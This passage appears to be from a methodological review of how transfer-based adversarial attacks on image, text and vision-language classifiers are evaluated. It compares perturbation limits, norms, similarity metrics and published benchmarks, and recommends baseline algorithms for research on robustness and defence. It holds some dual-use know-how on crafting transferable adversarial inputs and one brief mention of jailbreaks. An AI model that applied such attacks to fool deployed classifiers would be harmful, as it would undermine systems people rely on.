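OPS ranks first at both limits, but BFA, AWT and MEF rank in the opposite order at the smaller limit, and P2FA and FAP also swap places. These changes affect four of the 21 possible pairs of attacks. In the other 17, the same attack wins at both limits, so it wins however the two limits are weighted.

The reversals are also small. With equal weights, BFA averages 29.2% and MEF 29.0%, and with 500 images per victim some of this could be chance. The clearest case is the Swin transformer, where BFA leads MEF by 8.4 points at 16 and trails by 1.8 at 4. Crossing curves therefore make it hard to rank attacks of similar strength, but they don't stop anyone from telling a strong attack from a weak one. (DeepFool's wins over DI on easy images, in the study by Maho and colleagues, are a crossing of a similar kind.)

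Researchers who compare the robustness of models have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting a model's error at every perturbation size instead of measuring it at one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) then proved that comparing classifiers at a few sizes can badly mislead. For any two sets of sizes that don't overlap, there can be data and two classifiers such that one classifier makes fewer errors at every size in the first set, and the other makes fewer at every size in the second.

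Risse and colleagues also found reversals in published CIFAR-10 models. Of four training methods meant to make models robust, ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error at a perturbation limit of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three major conferences gave results for only one limit. They recommend publishing the whole curve of error against perturbation size. Researchers then don't have to choose how to weight different sizes, but where two curves cross, readers still have to decide which sizes matter to them.

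### Uncertainty about the measure of size

So far the example has taken for granted that everyone measures size in the same way. Changing the norm can reverse a comparison even between two linear models. If a linear model has weights w and an offset b, the distance from an image x to its decision boundary is

$$d_\infty = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1} \quad\text{in the L∞ norm,}\qquad d_2 = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2} \quad\text{in the L2 norm.}$$

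If a model relies on a single input value, the smallest change that fools it has the same size in both norms, say 3. If a model relies equally on four values, that change is twice as large in L2 as in L∞, say 4 and 2. The first model is then harder to fool in L∞ and easier to fool in L2. Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal in a pair of CIFAR-10 models, where one was more robust at an L∞ limit of 2/255 and the other at an L2 limit of 0.1, both common settings.

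PSNR and SSIM can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders, so measures of visibility don't settle which score to use. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) point out that a person may overlook a few altered pixels or a slight shift or rotation of the image. No single metric, they note, captures all of these exactly. They then ask what a defender loses by not knowing the right metric in advance.

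The proposed answer is an artificial classification problem. In the simplest version, each sample has three parts, and each part contains the correct class, encrypted with a different key. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. Under the metric, any change to two of the parts counts as too large for the attacker to make, but the attacker can change the third freely.

If the defender knows the metric before training, the defender stores the key to a protected part, and the attacker can do nothing. If the attacker can pick the metric after training, the attacker finds out which part the model reads, picks a metric that leaves that part unprotected, and replaces the part with an encryption of the wrong class. A model with room for all three keys would be safe, because it could use the majority result.

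The full construction has many more parts. In the paper's numerical example, a model of size 10¹⁰ is enough if the metric is known, but no model below 2.5 × 10¹² can withstand a metric chosen later. That is a factor of 250. (The formula in the theorem, half the number of parts times the key length, gives 5 × 10¹³, a factor of 5,000.)

The proof shows that such problems exist, and image classification may not be one of them. In the proof, the attacker can also query the finished model, which a one-shot transfer attacker can't do. Still, it is a good reason to interpret a low transfer success rate cautiously. A victim model that resists perturbations of a given L∞ size may do much worse against perturbations that are equally small by another measure, and more thorough L∞ testing wouldn't reveal this weakness.

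### Four uses of a transfer score

Even a perfect measure of size wouldn't lead to a single score, because people measure transfer for different reasons.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk to a deployed model? | The highest one-shot success rate that an attacker could reach with any available attack and source, at sizes that would escape notice |
| Which algorithm finds better directions? | Success-size curves with the same sources, victims and computation |
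| How alike are two models? | The success rate relative to how easily the victim fails anyway |
| Does a defence work? | The error rate under attacks designed for that defence, next to the error rate without an attack |

The same result can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD has an average success rate of 6.2% at a perturbation limit of 16 when the source is an ordinary ResNet-50. With an adversarially trained Swin transformer as the source, it reaches 78.5% on ordinary victims. A company that runs an ordinary classifier should worry about the 78.5%, since an attacker can download a robust model as easily as an ordinary one. But a researcher who compared that figure with MEF's 49.4% from ResNet-50 would wrongly conclude that PGD is the better algorithm.

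Using transfer rates to judge how similar two models are requires allowing for how easily the victim is fooled in general. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) train two copies of each victim from different random starting values and use the transfer rate between the copies as a base rate. In their example, 70% of the adversarial texts built on model C fool model A and 50% fool model B. If the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B, C is closer to B by this measure, because its transfer rate is 10 points below B's base rate and 20 points below A's.

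With base rates subtracted in this way, the method of splitting text into units (characters, parts of words or whole words) mattered most for news classifiers. Models that split text differently fell 28.6 points below the base rate, compared with 19.7 points for models with a different architecture and 6.6 for models with a different number of layers.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* instead divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the victim. PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled a robust ConvNeXt on 1.4% of images and a robust vision transformer on 8.4%. Direct attacks succeeded on 14.2% and 42.0%, respectively. The resulting ratios are 10% and 20%, which reduces the difference between the two victims from sixfold to twofold.

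Subtracting a transfer rate from its base and dividing it by that base can rank two results differently. A rate of 70% against a base of 90% falls 20 points short, more than the 15-point shortfall of a rate of 15% against a base of 30%, but it is also a larger share of its base (78% versus 50%). Neither correction makes transfer symmetric. Yuan and colleagues found that 35.7% of examples built on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text word by word), while 19.0% of those built on LSTMs fooled BERT-type models. Comparing two models' gradients directly may be a better way to measure only how similar the models are, because the result is the same in both directions.

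Testing a defence requires an attack made for it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* covers eight defences that clean an image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it. Their average error rate was 7.3% without an attack and 16.5% under PGD built on the classifier alone, with a perturbation limit of 4. When the attacker computed the gradient through a ninth cleaning method, a fast diffusion model, the images fooled the eight systems 79.5% of the time. The defences would have seemed to work if only the first attack had been tried, but the second result probably overstates the risk to an unknown system, since source and victim deliberately shared the same classifier.

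### High success with noise and blank images

A high success rate can also be worthless for all four purposes. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, ran well-known attacks on three ImageNet models and counted only images that the source model had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. These are some of the results, with perturbations in the units of each model's own input:

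| Source and attack | Average largest change | Width of input range | Success on the two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, PGD, ε = 8 | 1.99 | 2 | 100% and 100% |
| Inception v3, PGD, ε = 8/127.5 | 0.06 | 2 | 19% and 14% |
| VGG19, Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 144.5 | 255 | 100% and 100% |
| VGG19, Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 2.2 | 255 | 6% and 11% |

In the first row, the limit of 8 was meant for the 0 to 255 scale, but on Inception v3's much narrower scale it allowed any change, and the images were pure noise. In the third row, the attack software had forced the values into the range from 0 to 1, a tiny part of a scale 255 wide. On average, 99.4% of the values in those images were zero, so the images were nearly blank.

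Every model misclassifies a blank image. Such results reflect software errors more than properties of the attacks. Reporting the size of the perturbation would have exposed these errors at once, but the success rate did not reveal them, even with Lindqvist's strict selection of images. An attacker who wants a person to see one thing and a model another could not use noise.

### Units of size for text

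The usual perturbation limits differ between image datasets. For MNIST, Risse and colleagues list L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.3, or about 26 and 77 on the 0 to 255 scale. For CIFAR-10, they list 2, 4 and 8 on the same scale. They know of no stated reason for any of these limits. Text has no pixel values to limit, so researchers need a different unit.

Many set a minimum similarity instead of a maximum change. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) defines a valid adversarial text x′ by two conditions:

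$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x,x') \geq \varepsilon_{\min}$$

Sim is often the cosine similarity between numerical encodings of the original and altered texts, which are meant to reflect their meaning. Other measures count changed words or characters. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks against language models that review scientific papers, measures changes in both characters and meaning. It divides the number of characters changed in a sentence by the average length of the old and new versions. For meaning, it uses BERTScore, which compares two texts by a language model's internal representations of their words.

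A short film review shows how little the counts have to do with meaning:

| Change to "The film was good" | Words changed | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| "good" becomes "bad" | 25% | 18% |
| "good" becomes "excellent" | 25% | 46% |

Both edits change the same number of words, but the one that reverses the review's verdict changes fewer characters. A classifier that now labels the first review negative is correct. Similarity scores are supposed to catch such cases, but *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that BERTScore can miss an adjective replaced by its opposite, and concludes that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity reflects the quality of adversarial texts well.

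Yuan and colleagues avoided similarity scores. In their tests on 63 classifiers, an attack could replace a word only with a listed synonym of the same part of speech. When they compared success rates, they also capped the changes at 30% of the words. Even so, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush" in one of the texts that fooled all 63 models.

The cap on word replacements has the same weakness as an L∞ limit. Yuan and colleagues distilled a set of replacement rules from an ensemble of models and applied them to news texts. The rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time without any queries, while PWWS, which queries the victim about 176 times per text, scored 69.1%. But the rules replace words until they reach the cap, whereas PWWS normally stops as soon as the victim's answer changes, so the two attacks probably altered quite different shares of the text.

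### Images with questions

For models that take both an image and a question, researchers often keep the pixel limit and leave the question unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* does this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a limit of 4/255. Every system had the same question, language model and connecting layer (the projector), and differed only in the visual encoder, which turns the picture into features. CLIP is the ordinary encoder, and the other three are adversarially trained. The table shows how often the answer was wrong after the attack, counting only questions that all the systems had answered correctly before it.

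| Source encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

How to interpret a transfer success rate depends on the purpose. Images made to attack FARE succeed against SimCLIP only 11.6% of the time, but a direct attack on SimCLIP succeeds only 12.8% of the time, so the transferred images do 91% as well. This suggests that the two encoders have much the same weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about the danger to a commercial system, because the attacker wouldn't have the same language model.

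A pixel limit is enough when an attack changes only the picture. An attack that also reworded the question would need a common scale for changes to pixels and words, and there is no obvious one. Size may not matter at all for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce forbidden content. Wang and colleagues include them among transfer attacks on text generation, but the attacker often writes the whole prompt, so there may be no harmless original prompt that it has to resemble.

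### The case for keeping the convention

A flawed test that everyone uses is arguably better than several good ones that nobody shares. A plain success rate at 16/255 is easy to understand, takes one run per attack, and needs no weights, reference attacks or human judges. It also lets a new attack be compared with more than a hundred others in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With a new composite score, older attacks would have to be run again before they could be included in the comparison.

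How comparable the convention makes results is another matter. Both Wang and colleagues and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used the TransferAttack library in 2026, with ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 16:

| Attack | Benchmark, 12 victims | *Shared Vulnerabilities*, 3 victims |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 90% | 71.9% |
| MEF | 76% | 49.4% |
| BFA | 69% | 51.4% |

The rates differ by roughly 18 to 27 points, and MEF and BFA swap ranks. Different victim models and rules for choosing images could explain most of this. The source model may differ too, because Wang and colleagues note that torchvision's newer ResNet weights are more robust than its older ones. The convention makes attacks comparable within a benchmark, but a success rate from one paper is only a rough guide to what another would find.

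An agreed limit can also cause problems if people tune their methods to it. Risse and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the error curves of models trained to resist perturbations up to 0.1 changed slope at about that size. Something similar could happen to attacks developed at a limit of 16. P2FA leads FAP by 13 points at 16 and has no lead at 4, but this doesn't prove tuning, because all rates have to converge as the perturbation shrinks.

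The proposed limit of 4 reflects a worry that an attack at 16 may succeed just by spoiling the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* only partly supports this worry. PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled the victim models at 16, so a change of up to that size doesn't defeat them by itself. The 78.5% success rate from the robust Swin could come from damage to the picture or from weaknesses that the models share, and the rate doesn't show which.

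Moving the convention from 16 to 4 would make the attacks harder to tell apart. At 4, five of the seven attacks score between 5% and 9%, and MEF leads BFA by only eight or nine images per victim, so researchers would need to test many more images. Adding a run at 4 to the usual one at 16 would take about twice the computation, but it would keep results comparable with older papers and would have revealed the reversed ranking of BFA, AWT and MEF.

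## Proposed rules for evaluation, and which algorithms to run

Since 2019, at least six groups have proposed rules to replace or supplement the usual test at 16/255.

| Proposal | Year | Held fixed | Reported | What it tries to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Hospedales | 2019 | Clip range, after an attack with strong settings; whole pixel values | Accuracy at each clip range, also plotted against SSIM | Perturbations of wildly different size |
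| Chen and colleagues | 2021 | L∞ limit and, ideally, RMSE | Success rate with RMSE | Unequal total change under one limit |
| Maho and colleagues | 2023 | Direction of the perturbation; reference attacks | Smallest distance that fools the victim, turned into a score | Attacks that stop at different distances |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2023 | Settings within each type of attack | Success rate, five visibility measures, how easily software identifies the attack | Handicapped older attacks; neglect of visibility |
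| Wang and colleagues | February 2026 | Limit of 16, number of steps, source model, images | Success rate on 13 models | Missing baselines and unequal conditions |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | July 2026 | Limit of 4, a single source model, images that all systems get right | Success rates on source and victim, and sometimes their ratio | Errors due to distortion or present before the attack |

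The proposals only partly overlap. An evaluation could follow the July 2026 protocol exactly and still compare perturbations with very different RMSE. Equal RMSE wouldn't remove the disadvantage of an attack that computes one gradient per step when it is compared with one that averages 20.

Zhao and colleagues go furthest in equalising settings, covering more than copies and steps. All but one of their attacks on internal features disrupt the same middle layer of the source model, because the last layer gave much worse transfer. For attacks that modify the source model, they always use ResNet-50, since SGM needs a network with skip connections. Generation-based attacks have a second perturbation limit, used while training the generator. Varying that limit between 4 and 32 changed transfer by about 25% at a test limit of 16, and training limits from 8 to 16 worked best.

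### What Wang and colleagues recommend

Wang and colleagues end their benchmark with a list of issues that they think get too little attention. Their advice is to:

- compare attacks within the same type, and study separately how well attacks of different types combine
- use torchvision's updated ResNet weights
- save adversarial examples as ordinary image files, such as PNG or JPG, before testing them
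- report the computing cost, because many recent attacks gain transferability by averaging over more copies or samples
- pay more attention to stronger defences, targeted attacks and realistic conditions

They also want a mix of convolutional networks, vision transformers and defences among the victims.

A study that saves its adversarial images as JPG should give the quality setting, because JPG compression can remove part of the perturbation, while PNG stores whole pixel values exactly. *Shared Vulnerabilities* includes JPG compression among its defences. At a quality of 20%, compression cut PGD's success rate on ResNet-50 from 100% to 19.4%, and more than half of the remaining 19.4% could be errors that compression causes without any attack. The effect would be smaller for everyday JPG files, which have much higher quality.

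Success rates measured on the old model weights can't be compared directly with those measured on new ones, so anyone who follows this advice has to rerun the older attacks.

The number of gradients is easy to report but can mislead about how much computing an attack needs, so it is worth giving the running time too. One attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities* averages the gradient over several random passes through a purifier, a defence that cleans the image before classification. Going from five passes to ten doubled the number of gradients but raised the time per image from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes, because memory limits prevented the ten passes from running efficiently in parallel. The success rate against DiffPure rose only from 63.6% to 67.4%.

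### The July 2026 protocol

*Shared Vulnerabilities* allows only one-shot attacks from a single source model, which rules out ensembles.

The protocol responds to two supposed mistakes in common practice. The first is to treat a high untargeted success rate at 16/255 as proof that models share weaknesses, when the perturbation may simply have spoiled the picture. The second is to explain transfer by similar architecture. To avoid them, the researchers use four controls:

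- The main test is an untargeted attack at 4/255, to keep distortion small.
- A targeted attack at 16/255 serves as a second check on distortion.
- A third test transfers examples between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture, to separate the effect of architecture from that of robustness.
- All tests use one set of images that every system classifies correctly before the attack.

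In the main test, OPS still comes first, but its success rate is far lower than at a limit of 16. The table below gives the success rates from the other tests, with 500 images per model. The source for the targeted attacks was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the victims were ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer. The last two columns show untargeted attacks at a limit of 4.

| Attack | Targeted at 16, on the source | Targeted at 16, on victims | Targeted at 4, on victims | Ordinary to robust ResNet-50 | Robust to ordinary ResNet-50 |
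|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| FAP | 73.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| BFA | 27.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| P2FA | 64.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| AWT | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| OPS | 100.0% | 11.7% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| MEF | 61.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

In targeted attacks at 4/255, OPS succeeded in four of 1,500 attempts and the other six methods never succeeded. The researchers call this combination too strict for a main test, which seems right because a test can't rank attacks if nearly all of them never succeed.

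The targeted test at a limit of 16 changes the ranking more than the smaller limit does. AWT is third in the untargeted test at 16 but ties with PGD for last in the targeted one. The researchers argue that such drops in success rate mainly reflect poor transfer, since the attacks often still succeed on the source model. This is true of PGD and OPS, but AWT and BFA mostly failed on the source model too, so their low rates are weak evidence of poor transfer.

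The number of steps probably matters too. The July 2026 study lists ten steps for its attacks on classifiers, targeted or not, whereas Wang and colleagues allow 300 for targeted attacks. With 300 steps, OPS reached 24.8% on a Swin transformer, compared with 4.4% in the July 2026 study, and L2T reached 84.3%. Some attacks can therefore achieve targeted transfer at 16/255, but a test that stops after ten steps may miss it.

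The same-architecture test gives low rates in both directions, and the researchers conclude that a shared architecture isn't enough for transfer. That conclusion is fair but limited. The robust ResNet-50 is hard to fool at this limit even with direct attacks, as PGD computed on the model itself succeeds only 32.2% of the time. In the other direction, from the robust model to the ordinary one, PGD succeeds 5.6% of the time, twice its 2.8% average from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the three other architectures. Measuring how much architecture contributes would also require two separately trained ordinary ResNet-50s, which the test doesn't include.

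Using only images that every system classifies correctly removes clean errors, but the set changes whenever someone adds a victim. A later study with more models would have fewer and probably easier images, so its rates wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones. The researchers also don't seem to have followed the rule everywhere. In their experiments with purifiers, accuracy without an attack ranges from 87.0% to 97.8%, so some of those images must have been misclassified before the attack. It would be safer to report each victim's clean error even when the selection should make it zero.

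### Where the proposals conflict

**A limit of 4 or 16.** The choice can change a study's conclusions, as these success rates from *Shared Vulnerabilities* show:

| Comparison | Limit 4 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Between robust classifiers: PGD and OPS | 5.8% and 5.9% | 37.2% and 48.5% |
| From robust visual encoders: to each other and to ordinary CLIP | 8.2% and 1.8% | 30.7% and 29.7% |
| Eight purifiers: hardest and easiest to fool | 58.0% and 96.2% | 100% and 100% |

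At a perturbation size of 4, PGD does as well as OPS between robust classifiers. The researchers take this as a sign that transfer between such models comes from shared weaknesses rather than clever attack design. But at 16, OPS leads by 11 points, so design does seem to matter. Similarly, robust encoders appear to be a group with common weaknesses at 4, but at 16 their adversarial examples fool the ordinary encoder about as often as they fool each other.

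A sensible limit keeps success rates well away from both 0% and 100%, so it depends on the attacks and victims. The best reason to use the smaller limit is that an attack that always succeeds against purifiers can't show which purifier is stronger. But most attacks on ordinary classifiers are hard to tell apart at 4, so the simplest compromise is to run both limits. A targeted test can also help when untargeted attacks always succeed at 16. The attack that fooled all eight purifiers every time at 16 had targeted success rates between 62.0% and 96.6%.

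Adding random noise of plus or minus 16 to the same images could also test the worry about distortion. This noise has close to the largest RMSE that the limit allows. If the victims still classified most noisy images correctly, size alone couldn't explain a high success rate at 16. The check is imperfect because a smooth perturbation might hide more of the picture than noise of the same size does.

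Maho and colleagues search for the smallest perturbation that fools the victim, which requires feedback from the victim that the July 2026 protocol forbids. Researchers can still plot success rate against perturbation size in a strict transfer test by rerunning a fixed-limit attack at several limits. This takes more computation than the method of Petrov and Hospedales, who clip one finished perturbation.

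Researchers can also compare attacks at equal visibility instead of equal perturbation size. DiffBreak, an attack on purifiers, limits LPIPS rather than the largest change to any pixel value. *Shared Vulnerabilities* compares DiffBreak with its own attack by setting DiffBreak's LPIPS limit to 0.0258, the value for the paper's own perturbations. DiffBreak then fooled the eight purifiers 59.1% of the time on average, and the paper's attack fooled them 79.5% of the time. LPIPS has flaws as a measure of what people see, but an LPIPS limit is fairer to DiffBreak than an L∞ limit it wasn't designed for.

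**One attack alone or in combination.** Zhao and colleagues reduce each attack to its core idea, while Wang and colleagues build most of theirs on MI-FGSM. *Shared Vulnerabilities* ranks complete attacks of different types in one table. Wang and colleagues advise against this because such attacks can often be combined. The table can help someone choose a ready-made attack, but it can't show whether OPS would do even better with MEF's way of computing gradients.

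Running all four combinations would satisfy both sides. Suppose a plain baseline fools the victim on 20% of images, an old method on 45%, a new method on 40% and the two together on 50%. If a paper reports only the 45% and the 50%, readers see a gain of five points but don't learn that the new method alone is worse than the old one. All four runs should use the same number of gradients, or the gain may come from extra computation.

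*Shared Vulnerabilities* claims that common tests overestimate transferability, while *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* claims that they greatly underestimate it because they use only undefended source models. Both can be right, since they address different questions. The second study concerns how much damage an attacker can do to defended models, and an attacker is free to pick a robust source. *Shared Vulnerabilities* concerns how much of a success rate is due to weaknesses the models share. This is harder to judge with a robust source, because its perturbations may also distort the image more. A risk assessment should include robust sources, but a comparison of algorithms should report their results in separate columns.

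### Which algorithms to run

The evidence supports a small standard set, to which a researcher can add the new attack under study.

| Algorithm | Reason to include it | Setting to watch |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or PGD | Shows what plain iteration achieves | Step length and starting point |
| FGSM | Shows whether size alone could explain a result | Same L∞ limit as the other attacks |
| MI-FGSM | Many later attacks build on it | About ten steps |
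| DI | An old attack that many newer ones may not beat | As many copies as its rivals |
| OPS, MEF, BFA, DRA, LTP, MBA | Best untargeted attack of each type in the 2026 benchmark | Gradients per step and any training |

An evaluation should include I-FGSM or PGD as a plain baseline, because without one, readers can't separate the effect of the attack from that of a good source model. For instance, PGD's high success rate with the robust Swin transformer as the source is due to that model.

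Two plain baselines can still produce perturbations of very different sizes. Wang and colleagues run I-FGSM with steps of a tenth of the limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities* starts PGD at a random point, takes steps of a quarter of the limit, and keeps the image with the highest loss on the source model. With a limit of 16, these steps are 1.6 and 4. If the sign of each step were random, ten clipped steps of 4 from the original image would give an RMSE of about 10, twice that of ten steps of 1.6. A random start could change this further. A paper should therefore report the RMSE of both its baseline and its new attack.

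**FGSM** is a check on perturbation size that takes only one gradient per image. OPS, MEF, BFA, DRA and LTP all beat it by about 40 points or more in the 2026 benchmark. If an attack beats I-FGSM but not FGSM, its RMSE needs a closer look.

**MI-FGSM.** Many attacks in the 2026 benchmark build on it, so its own row shows how much each addition contributes.

**DI.** The disagreement about DI's rank is probably due to the number of copies, so an evaluation should run DI twice, once with a single copy and once with as many copies as the new attack uses. DEM, a similar attack, can replace the second DI run.

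**The leaders of each type.** OPS has the best support because it comes first in the benchmark and in all three transfer tests from the ordinary ResNet-50 to other architectures in *Shared Vulnerabilities*. But it does badly from robust sources. From the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one, OPS scores 2.2%, compared with 5.6% for PGD. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security* also found that OPS lost its lead on defended victims when the source was defended. MEF and BFA also have results in both 2026 studies.

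The evidence for DRA and LTP comes from a single benchmark. *Shared Vulnerabilities* uses AWT and FAP to represent their types. In the benchmark, AWT scores 72% against 86% for DRA, and FAP scores 39% against 73% for LTP, so the highest rate in *Shared Vulnerabilities* at a limit of 4 might have been higher with a different selection of algorithms. MBA needs a separate comparison with a plain ensemble, because it had four source models in the benchmark. DRA, LTP and MBA need training before the attack, so a researcher with little computing power could start with OPS, MEF and BFA.

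Targeted tests need different algorithms from untargeted ones. L2T has an average targeted success rate of 53% on the 12 models other than the source, and M3D, which trains a generator against two networks at once, averages 43%. BFA, one of the strongest untargeted attacks, rarely succeeds when it has to produce a particular label.

### Shared code

Nobody has to write these attacks from scratch:

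- TransferAttack, by Wang and colleagues, contains the attacks of the 2026 benchmark with their settings. *Shared Vulnerabilities* uses it for its attacks on classifiers.
- TransferAttackEval is the code for the comparison by Zhao and colleagues.
- AdvSM contains the implementation of *Shared Vulnerabilities*.
- RobustBench supplies robust models to use as sources or victims.
- Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are general attack libraries. Petrov and Hospedales took FGSM and I-FGSM from IBM's toolbox and Carlini and Wagner's attack from Foolbox.

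*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, also lists BlackboxBench, a published benchmark of black-box attacks.

Libraries have different defaults, and an update can change what a library supports. During Petrov and Hospedales's work, a new version of Keras stopped accepting 224 by 224 pixel images for the Inception networks, so they had to recommend an older version, such as 2.1.5. A paper should therefore name the library, its version and every setting that differs from the default.

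### A model report of one comparison

The report below combines elements of the proposals, and no single proposal asks for all of it. The figures for MI-FGSM and DI come from Zhao and colleagues, with success rates averaged over the four victims. A full report would also list each victim separately.

| Entry | MI-FGSM | DI | Proposal behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | All |
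| Victim models | DenseNet-121, VGG-19, Inception v3, vision transformer | Same | Wang and colleagues, for mixed architectures |
| Images | 5,000 that the source and the three convolutional victims get right | Same | *Shared Vulnerabilities*, which would include the transformer |
| Clean errors | 0% on the convolutional victims; transformer to be added | Same | *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
| Steps | 10 | 50 | Zhao and colleagues |
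| Copies per step | 1 | 5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gradients per image | 10 | 250 | Wang and colleagues |
| File format | To be added | To be added | Wang and colleagues |
| Success at 4/255 | To be added | To be added | *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
| Success at 8/255 | 46.0% | 62.8% | Petrov and Hospedales, for several limits |
| Success at 16/255 | 62.8% | 76.2% | Common practice |
| RMSE at 8/255 and 16/255 | 6.3 and 14.6 | 5.4 and 10.2 | Chen and colleagues |
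| SSIM at 16/255 (higher is less visible) | 0.576 | 0.713 | Petrov and Hospedales; Zhao and colleagues |
| LPIPS at 16/255 (lower is less visible) | 0.290 | 0.176 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Standard deviation over five runs | None, since the attack has no randomness | At most 1.3 points | Zhao and colleagues |

DI transfers better than MI-FGSM, but it computes 25 times as many gradients. Raising MI-FGSM to the same number of gradients wouldn't show whether they explain the difference, because copies of an unaltered image all have the same gradient, and running MI-FGSM for more than ten steps often makes it transfer worse. A column for DI with one copy and ten steps would be more informative. If DI still led there, the extra gradients couldn't be the reason.
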